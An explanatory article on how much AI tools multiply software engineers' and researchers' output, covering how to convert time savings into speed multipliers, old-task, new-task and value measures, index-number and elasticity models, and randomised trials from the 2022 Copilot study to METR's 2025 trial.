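# How much AI multiplies one person's research and engineering output, and how this is measured

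## What a productivity multiplier is and who wants to know it

A productivity multiplier is what a person produces with a tool divided by what they would have produced without it in the same time. Discussions of artificial intelligence (AI) mostly apply the term to software engineers and researchers. Software developers took up AI tools early, and their work leaves detailed records. An engineer who fixes six bugs in a week with AI, and would have fixed four by hand, has a multiplier of 1.5. A multiplier of 1 means the tool made no difference, and anything below 1 means it slowed the engineer down. Many researchers call this ratio "uplift", including those at METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and has run several of the main studies in this area.

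The six bugs the engineer fixed with AI can be counted, but the four the engineer would have fixed without it can only be estimated, because the week without AI never happened. Economists call that week a counterfactual, and every multiplier depends on an estimate of it. Some researchers randomly assign the tasks on which a developer may use AI, then compare the two groups of tasks. Others compare developers who adopted a tool with similar developers who had not, or ask people or another AI model to estimate how long the work would have taken without AI. Any error in the estimate carries over to the multiplier. If the engineer could have fixed five bugs without AI, the multiplier would be 1.2, and if only three, it would be 2.

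Guesses of this kind also tend to assume that the engineer would have done the same work without AI, only more slowly. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated how many hours AI saved the people who build Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. It treats those estimates as an upper bound because, without AI, these engineers would have built less or built things differently.

Comparing work with and without AI gets harder as the tools improve. In a trial that began in August 2025, METR (2026) paid developers $50 an hour to work on tasks they chose, and randomly decided whether they could use AI on each one. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they were holding back some tasks because they did not want to do them by hand. One likened working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The baseline is also ambiguous, because an engineer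 who loses the tools today after relying on them for a year may well be slower than the same engineer was in 2021.

### Who needs the number

Employers need to know the productivity multiplier because they pay for the tools. AI companies measure use of their models in tokens, small pieces of text a model reads or writes. One token is about three quarters of a word (O'Brien, 2026, *Workplaces look for cheaper AI as ‘tokenmaxxing’ fades as a corporate fad*).

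In *CEOs Now Being Forced to Reverse Course, Cut AI Spending*, Landymore (2026) cites research that puts spending at the most AI-intensive businesses at around $7,500 per employee per month. Uber capped token spending at $1,500 a month for each employee soon after one of its senior executives said that AI was not bringing clear productivity gains for its cost. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, took the opposite view. O'Brien quotes him as saying that something is wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year does not use $250,000 in tokens. Which of them has the better case depends on the multiplier. Huang's engineer costs 1.5 times as much with the tokens, so the work is cheaper only if the multiplier is above 1.5. Under Uber's cap, tokens add at most 10% to the cost of an engineer who costs $15,000 a month, so they pay for themselves at any multiplier above 1.1.

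Economists want to know whether gains on single tasks add up to more output for a firm or a country. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) reports that most estimated gains on single tasks lie between 15% and 50%, but output can still stall at whichever step people must do unaided. A common way to estimate the gain for the whole economy is to multiply the share of work that AI touches by the natural logarithm of the speedup on that work. METR retraces one such estimate, by Tamkin and McCrory, who found that people regularly use Claude for tasks that make up about 11% of work, weighted by wages, and that it cuts the time for those tasks by 80%, a fivefold speedup. The estimated gain is then 0.11 × ln 5, or a little over 17%. METR suspects that this is too high, because the fivefold figure comes from the requests people chose to bring to Claude and probably does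 not hold for other work in the same category.

AI companies also want to know the multiplier because, if AI speeds up AI research, the better AI that results may speed it up again. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), its voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, includes a threshold for this. Anthropic will treat the threshold as crossed if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if the pace of AI progress doubles and research automation plausibly accounts for much of the doubling.

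Doubling the pace of progress is harder than doubling each researcher's output, and readers of an earlier version of Anthropic's definition could not tell which of the two it meant. Anthropic (2026) rewrote the definition in April to say that it meant the pace. In its example, computing power grows threefold in a year and algorithms become three times as efficient, a ninefold advance overall. At double the pace, the same year would bring an 81-fold advance.

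The two quantities differ because AI progress also depends on computing power, and a faster researcher does not get more chips. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, cites a rule of thumb from Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of research equals the researcher multiplier to the power 0.55, times computing power to the power 0.45. With computing power held fixed, the researcher multiplier would have to reach about 3.5 before the pace doubled. The exponents are a judgement, and a different pair would change that figure a good deal, but it is hard to dispute that the pace rises by less than the researcher multiplier. Anthropic reported in 2026 that its model Claude Opus 5 had not crossed the threshold and was not close to substituting for the company's research staff.

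### How software is made, and with what tools

Most of the evidence comes from software development and uses its terms. A programmer writes lines of code in files, and the files of one project make up a repository. A commit is a bundle of related changes that the programmer saves with a short description. In a shared project, work often starts from an issue, a note that describes a bug or a wanted feature. After dealing with the issue, the programmer opens a pull request, a proposal to merge the changes into the project. A colleague then reviews it, reading and testing the code and perhaps asking for corrections, before the changes go in. A release is a version of the project that the maintainers package, with a version number, for people to use.

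Researchers can count output at each of these stages, and a tool may speed up one stage without speeding up the next. The tools have changed a great deal since 2022, and Demirer and colleagues sort them into three generations.

The first is autocomplete. GitHub, a platform where programmers store and share code, launched GitHub Copilot in June 2022. Copilot suggests code as the programmer types, and the programmer accepts or ignores each suggestion. After ChatGPT appeared that November, many programmers also began pasting questions and code into chatbots, but the next real change in how they worked came in early 2025 with interactive agents. An interactive agent takes a task in plain words, explores the project, edits several files, runs the tests and tries again when they fail, while the programmer watches and approves the changes. One example is Claude Code, which Anthropic released as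 a research preview in February 2025.

Autonomous agents followed within months. GitHub introduced its own on 19 May 2025. A programmer assigns it an issue, as they would to a colleague, and the agent works alone on a remote computer until it has a draft pull request. The distinction between the two kinds of agent has since blurred, because Claude Code and Codex can work either way.

A multiplier therefore needs to be reported with its date and the tool used. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* estimates that in March 2024 the company's best model could complete software tasks that would take a person about four minutes. A year later the figure was about an hour and a half, and a year after that it was twelve hours. Even a sound trial from 2022 may reveal very little about an engineer who hands whole tasks to an agent.

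### What counts as output, and how to convert the figures

"Output" can mean several things, and the simplest approach is to hold it fixed and measure time. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023) asked freelance programmers to write the same small web server, half of them with Copilot, and timed how long each took to write code that passed twelve automatic tests. The method is clean, but the result applies only to the task the researchers chose.

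Other researchers fix the time and count items, such as lines of code, commits or pull requests. These counts are easy to collect in large numbers, but they can rise even when programmers accomplish no more. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) points out that AI may write longer code that does the same job, or lead programmers to split one pull request into several.

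Employers and laboratories ultimately care about value. In a survey of 349 technical workers, METR (2026) defined value as whatever the worker, their team or their leadership would find valuable. One question was how many months the worker would have needed, without AI, to deliver work as valuable as last month's. This question comes closest to measuring what people want to know, and it is also the hardest to answer.

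Results arrive in different forms as well, and the commonest trap lies in the step from time to speed. Suppose a task takes T hours without AI, and AI changes that time by a fraction d, so that the task now takes T(1 + d) hours. Speed is tasks per hour, the reciprocal of time, so the multiplier is T divided by T(1 + d), or

1 / (1 + d).

Peng and colleagues measured an average of 160.89 minutes without Copilot and 71.17 minutes with it. That is 55.8% less time, so d is −0.558 and the multiplier is 2.26. But they describe the Copilot group as "55.8% faster", which a reader would naturally take to mean a multiplier of 1.56. They also compare the 55.8% with participants' guess that Copilot raised their productivity by 35%, and call the guess an underestimate. If participants meant speed, their guess should be compared with a gain of 126%, and they underestimated by far more.

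Becker and colleagues acknowledge a milder form of the same looseness in a footnote, where they note that "speedup" refers to a rate although they report changes in time. In their trial, AI made tasks take 19% longer, which converts to a speed multiplier of 0.84. The table gives this result and three others as speed multipliers, with the confidence interval (the range of values the data leave plausible) for each.

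| Result as reported | Change in time, d | Multiplier | Interval for the multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| One set exercise with autocomplete, 2022: 55.8% less time | −0.558 | 2.26 | 1.27 to 9.1 |
| Experienced open-source developers, early 2025: 19% more time | +0.19 | 0.84 | 0.72 to 0.98 |
| Some of the same developers in a later trial: 18% less time | −0.18 | 1.22 | 0.92 to 1.61 |
| New recruits to the later trial: 4% less time | −0.04 | 1.04 | 0.92 to 1.18 |

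A small error in a large time saving becomes a large error in the multiplier. Cutting the time by 50% doubles speed, cutting it by 80% makes speed five times as high, and cutting it by 90% makes it ten times as high. This is why the first interval in the table extends to 9.1. Counts are simpler, since a 180% rise in commits is a multiplier of 2.8 on commits.

Estimates vary widely even on the same scale. Demirer and colleagues estimate that developers who had adopted all three generations of tools produced 17.3 times as many lines of code but only 1.3 times as many releases. In METR's survey, the median reported gain was threefold for speed and 1.4 to 2 times for value, depending on how the question was worded. Anthropic found that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but said this almost certainly overstates the true gain.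 A METR researcher (2026) estimated time savings of about 1.5 to 13 times for seven colleagues on the tasks they gave to Claude Code. The researcher treated these figures as a soft upper limit on the multiplier and thought the true value was substantially lower.

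## Why the same facts give several different multipliers

Knowing exactly how much faster AI makes each of an engineer's tasks is not enough to determine the engineer's multiplier, because people who get AI tools change what they work on. They write more code because it takes less time to write, and they take on jobs they would once have skipped. To compare a week with AI to a week without it, a researcher has to choose which week's tasks to time both with and without AI, and the two choices give different answers.

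### One working day, three answers

Suppose an engineer works 8 hours a day and, before AI, spent 4 hours writing code and 4 on other work, such as planning and writing documents. If one unit is the amount of either kind of work that takes an hour without AI, the old day produced 4 units of each. AI now makes coding four times as fast but doesn't speed up the other work. If the engineer still spends 4 hours on each, the new day produces 16 units of code and 4 of other work.

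The old day's work, 4 hours of coding and 4 of other work, would take 5 hours with AI instead of 8, because the coding would take 1 hour. That is a multiplier of 1.6. The new day's work would take 20 hours by hand instead of 8, with 16 for coding and 4 for other work, so the multiplier is 2.5. Neither multiplier accounts for the value of the extra code. Suppose a day's value is the square root of the product of code and other work, so extra code adds less and less value unless other work also grows. Value then rises from √(4 × 4) = 4 to √(16 × 4) = 8, a multiplier of 2.0.

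The 1.6 is the old-task speedup, the 2.5 is the new-task speedup and the 2.0 is the value multiplier. METR separated the three in a note of May 2026, under the names uplift on old tasks, uplift on new tasks and uplift in value. A formal companion, Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, extends them to any number of tasks. Say that a task takes t hours without AI and t′ hours with it, and that the person does it x times in the old period and x′ times in the new one. With Σ meaning "add up over all tasks",

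old-task speedup = Σ t·x / Σ t′·x

new-task speedup = Σ t·x′ / Σ t′·x′

value multiplier = V(x′) / V(x)

where V is whatever the person wants as much of as possible, such as profit or finished papers. Some goals have no natural scale, and for those Cunningham and Whitfill measure value in time. They take the hours a person would need without AI to do as well as they now do, choosing the best mix of tasks for the purpose, and divide by the hours it takes with AI.

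METR works through a similar day with two different speedups. With the larger one, a document still takes an hour, but a pull request takes 1 hour instead of 5. An engineer who spends 4 hours on each kind of work goes from finishing 4 documents and 0.8 of a pull request to finishing 4 of each. The old output now takes 4.8 hours instead of 8, and the new output would take 24 hours without AI. The table shows METR's two cases and the fourfold one, and adds a case with a speedup of 20.

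| Speedup on coding | Old-task speedup | Value multiplier | New-task speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 1.33 | 1.41 | 1.50 |
| 4x | 1.60 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 5x | 1.67 | 2.24 | 3.00 |
| 20x | 1.90 | 4.47 | 10.50 |

At a twofold coding speedup, the choice of measure makes little difference. At twentyfold, the same day counts as a 1.9-fold gain on the old-task measure and a 10.5-fold gain on the new-task measure. As coding gets faster, the new-task speedup keeps rising, but the old-task speedup can never exceed 2 here because 4 hours of other work remain.

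Few studies measure exactly one of the three multipliers. In METR's trials, for example, developers wrote their own task lists when AI already existed but they might not be allowed to use it. METR suspects that those lists fall between old tasks and new ones, so it is hard to tell which multiplier the results measure.

### Why they come in that order

Economists have the same problem when they measure the cost of living. When the price of a good falls, shoppers buy more of it, so a statistician must choose which basket of goods to price. The Laspeyres index compares the cost of the old basket, bought before the price change, at old and new prices. The Paasche index does the same for the new basket. If we treat the time a task takes as its price, the old-task speedup is the reciprocal of the Laspeyres index, and the new-task speedup is the reciprocal of the Paasche index.

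The Russian economist Konüs proposed in 1924 that the true index should compare the lowest cost of reaching the same standard of living at the two sets of prices. Nobody can observe that cost directly, but *The Economic Approach to Index Number Theory* (Diewert, 2021) retraces the proof that each basket gives a bound on the true index. A shopper can always reach the old standard of living by buying the old basket, and may be able to reach it for less by switching to goods that have become cheaper. The Laspeyres index may therefore understate how much cheaper life has become, but never overstates it. The Paasche index errs the other way, because a shopper at the old prices might have reached the new standard of living with a cheaper basket than the new one.

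The engineer's day shows both errors. With AI, repeating the old day's work takes 5 hours, but 8 units of code and 2 of other work are equally valuable under the square-root rule (√(8 × 2) = 4) and take only 4 hours. The multiplier is 8 / 4 = 2.0, so 1.6 was too low. By hand, repeating the new day's work would take 20 hours, but 8 units each of code and other work would be equally valuable and take only 16. The multiplier is again 16 / 8 = 2.0, so 2.5 was too high.

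The proof assumes that the engineer knows how much AI speeds up each task and divides the day to get the most value. This holds in the example, because the square-root rule makes an even split of hours the best choice at any speed. Cunningham and Whitfill also assume that doing twice as much of every task is worth exactly twice as much. Diewert calls the matching assumption about shoppers fairly restrictive, and evidence on how people spend extra income contradicts it. If value does not grow in proportion to work, the value multiplier depends on whether one tries to match the old day's value or the new day's. The old-task speedup is still a floor for the multiplier that matches the old day's value, and the new-task speedup is still a ceiling for the one that matches the new day's, but neither multiplier has to lie between the two speedups.

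Diewert also uses the Fisher index, the square root of the Laspeyres index times the Paasche index, to get an estimate from the two bounds. It is exactly right for a family of value rules that includes the square-root rule. Here √(1.6 × 2.5) is indeed 2.0, and √(1.67 × 3) is 2.24. For other rules it is a good approximation when the bounds are close together. A researcher who had timed both the old tasks and the new ones could use it for a twofold speedup, but the estimate would be much less certain in the last row of the table, where the bounds are 1.9 and 10.5.

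### Cadillac tasks

The gap between the new-task speedup and the value multiplier is widest for tasks that people do only because AI has made them quick. METR calls these Cadillac tasks. The name comes from a comparison in Cunningham (2026). *LLM Time-Saving and Demand Theory* compares AI to a change that makes a Cadillac cost the same as a Toyota and leaves other prices alone. A Toyota owner who switches is better off, but by less than the old price difference, because they had never been willing to pay it.

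Suppose the engineer would like a dashboard for a project's data. It would take 40 hours to build by hand, and the engineer would build it only if it took 2 hours or less. AI cuts the time to 1 hour and does not affect any other task, so the old-task speedup is 1. In an 8-hour day, the engineer now does 7 hours of ordinary work and builds a dashboard worth another 2, so the value multiplier is 9/8, or 1.125. The same day's work would have taken 47 hours by hand, so the new-task speedup is 47/8, or 5.9. If the dashboard would have taken 400 hours by hand, the new-task speedup would be 51, and the value multiplier would still be 1.125.

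Cunningham and Whitfill explain this with a demand curve, which shows how many times a person does a task depending on how many hours it takes. The curve slopes down because people do a task less often when it takes longer. When AI cuts the time from t to t′, the gain in hours is the area under the curve between those two points. Multiplying the time saved per task by the old number of tasks gives a rectangle that fits under the curve and understates the gain, while multiplying by the new number gives one that extends above the curve and overstates it. The curve for a Cadillac task is L-shaped. It is high when the task takes almost no time, then drops nearly to zero and stays flat. The area under it is small, but the new-task rectangle is as tall as the curve's highest point and as wide as the whole fall in time. For the dashboard, the area is 1 hour and the rectangle is 39. Since the rectangle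 widens with every hour the task would have taken by hand, the new-task speedup can exceed the value multiplier by any amount.

One of the two researchers recognised this pattern in his own work. He began building personal apps with Claude Code once Claude Opus 4.5 could produce a working one at the first attempt. Work that would have taken months now took minutes, which felt like an enormous gain. But he had built almost no such apps before, even after earlier tools had made them easier to build, and he took this as evidence that they were not worth much to him. Cunningham gives an example with literature reviews, in which 5 minutes a day with ChatGPT replaces 8 hours of reading. This appears to fit 16 hours of work into an 8-hour day, but a person without AI would have skipped most of the reading.

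Such choices also set a lower limit on value. The engineer gave up an hour of ordinary work for the dashboard, so the dashboard must be worth at least as much as that work. Kwa applies this reasoning to code that METR's staff would never have written by hand, such as a diagram of how a project's tasks depend on each other or a complete redo of its statistics for one sanity check. Most of the staff get less than a 25-fold speedup on such code. If they spend their time sensibly, the code must be worth at least a twenty-fifth as much as core code that would take as long to write by hand.

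It is harder to say how common these tasks are. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers, who estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude would not have been done otherwise. That work included data dashboards, but also documentation and tests, which may be worth much more than the effort people used to put into them. The self-reported 27% is therefore better read as a rough upper limit on the share of Cadillac tasks. Cunningham and Whitfill suspect that Cadillac tasks are common and partly explain why workers feel two to ten times as productive while growth in the wider economy remains modest.

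Statisticians have a method for new goods that would also work here. They fill in the missing price for the period before a product existed with its reservation price, which Diewert describes as the price just high enough that nobody buys the product. The equivalent for the dashboard is 2 hours, the longest it could have taken before the person dropped it. Using 2 instead of 40 in the new-task formula gives 9 hours divided by 8, which is the true value multiplier. To apply this method, a researcher would ask people both how long a task would have taken by hand and how long it could have taken before they dropped it.

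### From part of a job to the whole

Often the only known facts are that AI speeds up one kind of work by some factor and that this work used to fill some share of the day. The best-known way to get from there to the whole is Amdahl's law, which the computer engineer Gene Amdahl put forward in 1967 in a paper on the limits of parallel computing. If a share f of the time goes to work that becomes s times as fast, and nothing else changes, the whole job becomes faster by

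1 / ((1 − f) + f/s).

If AI makes half of the original work (f = 1/2) 4 times as fast (s = 4), the overall speedup is 1.6, the same as the old-task speedup. *Between Spark and Silicon* (2026), on AI in chip design, gives an example in which generating the design takes 20% of the time. Making that step 20 times as fast makes the whole process only 1.235 times as fast, and making it instant would raise this to 1.25. The limit is 1 / (1 − f), so an engineer who spends half the day coding can at most double their overall speed through faster coding alone.

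Amdahl's law applies to a fixed job whose steps are done in sequence. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026), a study of how much human effort AI-assisted work still needs, cites it alongside a 1988 reply by the computer scientist John Gustafson, who argued that people use faster machines to take on larger problems in the same amount of time. If a share f of the new day goes to work done s times faster, Gustafson's speedup is (1 − f) + f·s, or 0.5 + 0.5 × 4 = 2.5 for the engineer. Amdahl's law thus gives the old-task speedup and Gustafson's gives the new-task speedup, but neither accounts for the value of the larger problem.

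For that, economists use a production function, a formula that turns amounts of different kinds of work into total value. The simplest is the Cobb-Douglas function. With code raised to the power β and other work to the power 1 − β, where β is the share of time that went to coding, a rise in code output by a factor M with other work unchanged gives

multiplier = M^β.

The square-root rule is a Cobb-Douglas function with equal shares, so β is one half. The engineer writes four times as much code, which gives a multiplier of 4^0.5 = 2.0. Kwa uses the same rule to interpret the eightfold rise in merged code at Anthropic. If AI also made the rest of the job 1.3 times as fast, the engineer's multiplier would rise from 2.0 to 2.0 × 1.3^0.5 = 2.28 under this rule, and from 1.6 to 1.96 under Amdahl's law.

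Under Cobb-Douglas, people never change how they split their hours. The CES function, short for constant elasticity of substitution, drops that restriction. The elasticity of substitution, σ, says how easily more of one kind of work makes up for a lack of the other. Kwa compares complements, where σ is below 1, to left and right shoes, and substitutes, where it is above 1, to butter and margarine. For a person who divides their time as well as possible,

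multiplier = [β·g^(σ−1) + (1 − β)]^(1/(σ−1)),

where g is the speedup per hour of coding. At σ = 0 this is Amdahl's law, as σ approaches 1 it becomes g^β, and as σ grows without limit it approaches g. The next table applies it to the engineer, with coding four times as fast in every row. The old-task speedup is 1.6 throughout.

| Elasticity σ | Hours of coding in the new day | Value multiplier | New-task speedup |
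|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (strict complements) | 1.6 | 1.60 | 1.60 |
| 0.5 | 2.7 | 1.78 | 2.00 |
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 4.0 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| 2 | 6.4 | 2.50 | 3.40 |
| Unlimited (perfect substitutes) | 8.0 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

With strict complements, the engineer needs code and other work in fixed proportions, so the mix never changes and all three measures agree. Faster coding helps only by freeing hours for other work. The engineer ends up coding for 1.6 hours a day and producing 6.4 units of each. If coding became instant, all 8 hours would go to other work, and the day would yield 8 units of each, twice the old output. No coding tool could do more than that, even for the quantity of code, because the engineer would have no use for extra code. *O-Ring Automation*, by Gans and Goldfarb, studies a related model in which the qualities of tasks multiply, so one badly done task lowers the value of the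 rest. There too, when a machine takes over some tasks, the worker spends the freed time on the others. Automating one task also changes the gain from automating the next, so adding up the gains task by task gives the wrong total.

The ceiling rises quickly with the elasticity, σ. At σ = 0.5, instant coding would make the engineer 4 times as productive, and at σ = 1 or above the gain has no limit. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 for software. In a model where human effort at the later stages is fixed, they prove that a ceiling exists whenever σ is below 1.

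Cunningham guesses the opposite, that AI mostly speeds up work that substitutes for other work. The two views conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different elasticities. Demirer and colleagues estimate how well abundant code makes up for scarce review and integration within one product. Cunningham has in mind fact-checking, literature reviews and charts, which a person can do more or less of as AI makes them faster. An engineer's tasks may be strong complements within a project, while the small jobs around it substitute easily for one another.

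The elasticity also determines how much it matters whether a share of time was measured before or after AI. Cunningham works out the gain from a fivefold speedup on tasks that take up 10% of a person's time. If the 10% was measured before AI, the gain is 8.7% for strict complements and 40% at σ = 2. If it was measured after AI, the gain is 40% for strict complements and 8.7% at σ = 2. This is because AI reduces the share of time spent on those tasks if they are strict complements, so a 10% share after AI was more than a third before. At σ = 2 the share grows, so it was only about 2% before. The gain is the same for both measurements only at σ = 1, where it is 17.5%.

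A researcher who knows what share of working time a task takes before and after AI speeds it up can work out σ, the elasticity of substitution. For example, an engineer might spend half the day coding before coding becomes four times as fast. If coding still takes half the day afterward, σ is 1, and if it rises to 80%, σ is 2.

This works only if the elasticity is the same at every speed, which Cunningham doubts for large speedups. Suppose someone finds a way to turn lead into gold, and the price of gold falls by 99%. A household that spent nothing on gold seems to gain nothing. But a year later it spends 1% of its income on gold pipes and pans, and at the old price it would have needed about twice its income to buy everything it now buys. Gold replaces steel only once it is very cheap, so households' response to a small price drop would reveal little about their response to a 99% drop. Cunningham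 would rather trace the whole demand curve. One way is to ask people which tasks they would choose with and without AI. Another is to add a delay to each use of the tool, such as a minute of puzzles, and observe which tasks people drop.

### When the ranking fails

The ranking depends on people choosing well how to spend their time, and they may not. The trial that found developers 19% slower with AI also found that they overestimated its effect by about 40 percentage points. Suppose AI makes the engineer's coding four times as fast but makes documents take 25% longer, and the engineer, believing that it speeds up both, spends 7 hours on documents and 1 hour on coding. The old list of tasks would now take 6 hours, an old-task speedup of 1.33. The new day's work would take 9.6 hours by hand, a new-task speedup of 1.2. The value multiplier is 1.18, so the old-task speedup is now the highest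 of the three.

The ranking can fail when the engineer spends time learning, even if beliefs are accurate. If the engineer practises with a new agent for 2 hours of the day and splits the other 6 evenly, the day produces 12 units of code and 3 of other work. Its value is 1.5 times that of the old day, which is below the old-task speedup of 1.6. The practice may raise output next month, but a study that ends this week would count only the output lost to it.

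Enjoyment has a similar effect. Kwa suspects that coding has become more fun with AI and that people spend more time on it as a result. An engineer who codes for 7 hours and leaves 1 for everything else has a new-task speedup of 3.6 and a value multiplier of 1.3, again below 1.6. *But I Like Doing This! Enjoyable Tasks, Contracting, and Automation* (Gans, 2026) shows that an employer may find this hard to prevent, because an hourly contract can set a minimum time for a task but cannot stop workers from spending extra time on tasks they like. Gans finds that this by itself gives the employer a reason to automate the tasks workers enjoy.

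People can also avoid using AI on work it would speed up because they enjoy doing that work themselves. The staff Anthropic surveyed said that, on average, 44% of the work they did with Claude was work they would not have enjoyed doing themselves, and one engineer reported that the more exciting a task was, the less likely they were to use Claude on it. Someone who keeps the interesting tasks for themselves may be holding back the ones where AI would add the most value.

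The ranking also depends on researchers being able to define a single task, and METR points out that there is no standard way to divide a working day into tasks. Tamkin and McCrory built their 17% estimate from old tasks, so it should be a lower bound, but METR suspects that it is too high. One entry on their task list covers translators rewriting documents of every kind, while a typical request to Claude may be to translate one paragraph into French. METR argues that if people shift towards the requests AI handles best within each entry, even a very large observed speedup could come with almost no gain in value.

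## Randomised trials with software developers

The examples so far assumed that we know how long each task takes with and without AI. It is hard to measure both, because an engineer who has finished a task one way already knows how to do it the second time. A randomised trial avoids this problem by randomly choosing who works with AI, or which tasks they may use it on. With enough people or tasks, the two groups are alike on average, so a difference too large to be luck must come from the AI or from something in the trial itself.

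Trials with software developers can randomise people or tasks, and can assign the work or let developers do their own. The published results differ partly because of these design choices and partly because the tools have changed so much since 2022.

### Autocomplete, 2022 to 2024

Peng and colleagues ran their trial between 15 May and 20 June 2022, just before GitHub made Copilot generally available. Three of the four researchers worked for Microsoft or for GitHub, which Microsoft owns. They hired 95 programmers through the freelancing site Upwork and randomly chose 45 to receive Copilot and a one-minute introductory video. The other 50 could use anything except Copilot, including web searches. Everyone wrote the web server in JavaScript. Pay depended on speed, from $160 for finishing within half an hour down to $20 for taking more than two and a half hours.

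The interval around this trial's multiplier of 2.26 is so wide partly because only 35 people in each group finished. The averages leave out the ten people with Copilot and the fifteen without it who did not finish. If most of them got stuck, the true gain may have been larger. Other features of the trial probably made Copilot look better than it would in ordinary work. The job advert listed a maximum of about an hour for the task, but the group without Copilot averaged nearly three times that, so many of them may have been writing an unfamiliar kind of program. Becker and colleagues add that a basic web server probably resembles much of the models' training code.

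Google found a much smaller gain than the Copilot trial when it gave 96 of its own developers a set task in the summer of 2024. *How much does AI impact development speed?* (Paradis, Grey and colleagues, 2024) reports that developers with AI were about 21% faster after adjusting for other factors. Thomas (2026), a German team lead who reviewed the trial evidence in *Was LLMs beweisbar leisten, und wo die Belege aufhören*, gives the raw times as 96 minutes with AI and 114 without, a multiplier of 1.19. The tools were two years newer than those in the Copilot trial, so the smaller gain is probably due to the task and the people. The estimate is also uncertain, as Paradis and colleagues call their confidence interval large.

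*The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) studied developers' ordinary work, most of which a set exercise leaves out. The experiments took place at Microsoft, the consulting firm Accenture and an unnamed Fortune 100 electronics manufacturer. The companies ran them themselves to decide how widely to adopt Copilot, and randomly chose which developers or teams got access first. Across 4,867 developers, the researchers estimate that using Copilot raised the number of pull requests each developer completed per week by 26.08%, a multiplier of 1.26.

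The standard error of that estimate is 10.3 percentage points. A standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value due to chance alone, and the usual 95% interval extends about two standard errors on either side of the estimate. The table applies this calculation to each company.

| Company | Trial period | Developers | Rise in weekly pull requests | Standard error | Approximate interval |
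|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | Sept 2022 to Apr 2023 | 1,521 | 27.4% | 12.9 | 2% to 53% |
| Accenture | July to Dec 2023 | 316 | 17.9% | 18.7 | −19% to 55% |
| Unnamed manufacturer | Sept to Oct 2023 | 3,030 | 54.0% | 42.6 | −30% to 138% |
| All three | | 4,867 | 26.1% | 10.3 | 6% to 46% |

Only Microsoft's result is distinguishable from zero by itself. Even with nearly five thousand developers, the weekly counts of completed pull requests were very noisy, because the average Microsoft developer completed less than one a week and many completed none.

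Low uptake made the problem worse. Only 8.5% of the Microsoft developers with access to Copilot signed up in the first two weeks, and two reminder emails in February 2023 raised the share to 42.5%. Over the first 29 weeks, developers with access completed 3.9% more pull requests than those without, a difference well within the range of chance. But that comparison includes developers who ignored the offer. If Copilot had no effect on them, the whole 3.9% came from the users. The average gap in uptake between the groups was about 18 percentage points, so the effect per user was 3.9 / 0.18, or about 22%. Dividing by 0.18 also makes the standard error more than five times as large. For the figures in the table, Cui and colleagues use a refined version of this method that gives more weight to the weeks when the gap in uptake was largest.

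The researchers also ignored the random assignment and compared developers who had started using Copilot with those who had not yet started. This gave a rise of 7.6% at Microsoft, where the experiment gave 27.4%, and of 52.7% at Accenture, where the experiment gave 17.9%. These gaps may partly be noise, but they don't support the idea that comparisons without randomisation always exaggerate the gain.

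Less experienced developers seemed to gain more. At Microsoft, newer staff completed 39% more pull requests with Copilot and longer-serving staff 13% more, and junior developers gained more than senior ones. The estimates are too noisy for either difference to be statistically significant. Peng and colleagues had found the same tendency among their freelancers, just short of statistical significance, so two quite different trials give the pattern some support.

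Cui and colleagues found no sign that code quality fell at Microsoft, where reviewers approved a larger share of the code. But at Accenture, the share of successful compilation attempts fell by 17%. Accenture also abandoned another experiment after laying off 42% of the participants. Including that experiment, with a cautious guess at who had used Copilot, lowers the overall estimate from 26% to 21%.

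*Dear Diary* (2024), a three-week trial at a large software company, followed 106 developers, some new to Copilot, some without access and some who already used it. According to Thomas, the activity records showed no shift in the number of changes or the time they took, yet 84% of participants said their daily work had changed for the better. The trial was too short and too small to rule out a modest gain. Wittig and Mailach (2026) reviewed the wider literature on coding assistants in *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* and found that it does not yet support any simple conclusion that holds across settings.

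### METR's first trial

The companies' trials covered real work but counted pull requests, which developers can split or pad. Peng and colleagues timed developers on a fixed task, but few engineers would ever do that task on the job. In early 2025, METR tried to avoid both problems by timing developers on tasks they had chosen and described before anyone knew whether AI would be allowed.

METR recruited 16 developers who contributed regularly to large open-source projects. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years and made about 1,500 commits. The projects were about ten years old, averaged 1.1 million lines of code, and had strict rules for what reviewers would accept. METR paid the developers $150 an hour.

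Each developer listed real issues they planned to work on, splitting any likely to take more than two hours, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each issue, with equal probability, to allow or forbid generative AI. When AI was allowed, developers could use any tool or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in chat and an agent that can edit files and run commands, with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, Anthropic's leading models at the time. The developers recorded their screens, submitted the work for normal review and reported how long it had taken, including the time spent on corrections the reviewer asked for.

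Randomising tasks, so that every developer works both with and without AI, removes much of the noise from differences between people. METR's interval for the effect on time, from 16 developers and 246 tasks, is 37 percentage points wide. Cui and colleagues needed 4,867 developers to get an interval about 40 points wide for the effect on pull requests.

METR estimated the effect with the equation

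log T = α + β·A + δ·log F + ε,

where T is the time a task took, A is 1 if the developer could use AI and 0 if not, F is the developer's own forecast of the time without AI, and ε is whatever the other terms leave unexplained. The change in time due to AI is e^β − 1. The forecast is there because chance gave the AI group slightly harder tasks. Without it, the 136 tasks with AI took 34% longer on average than the 110 without. With it, the figure falls to 19%, with an interval from 2% to 39%.

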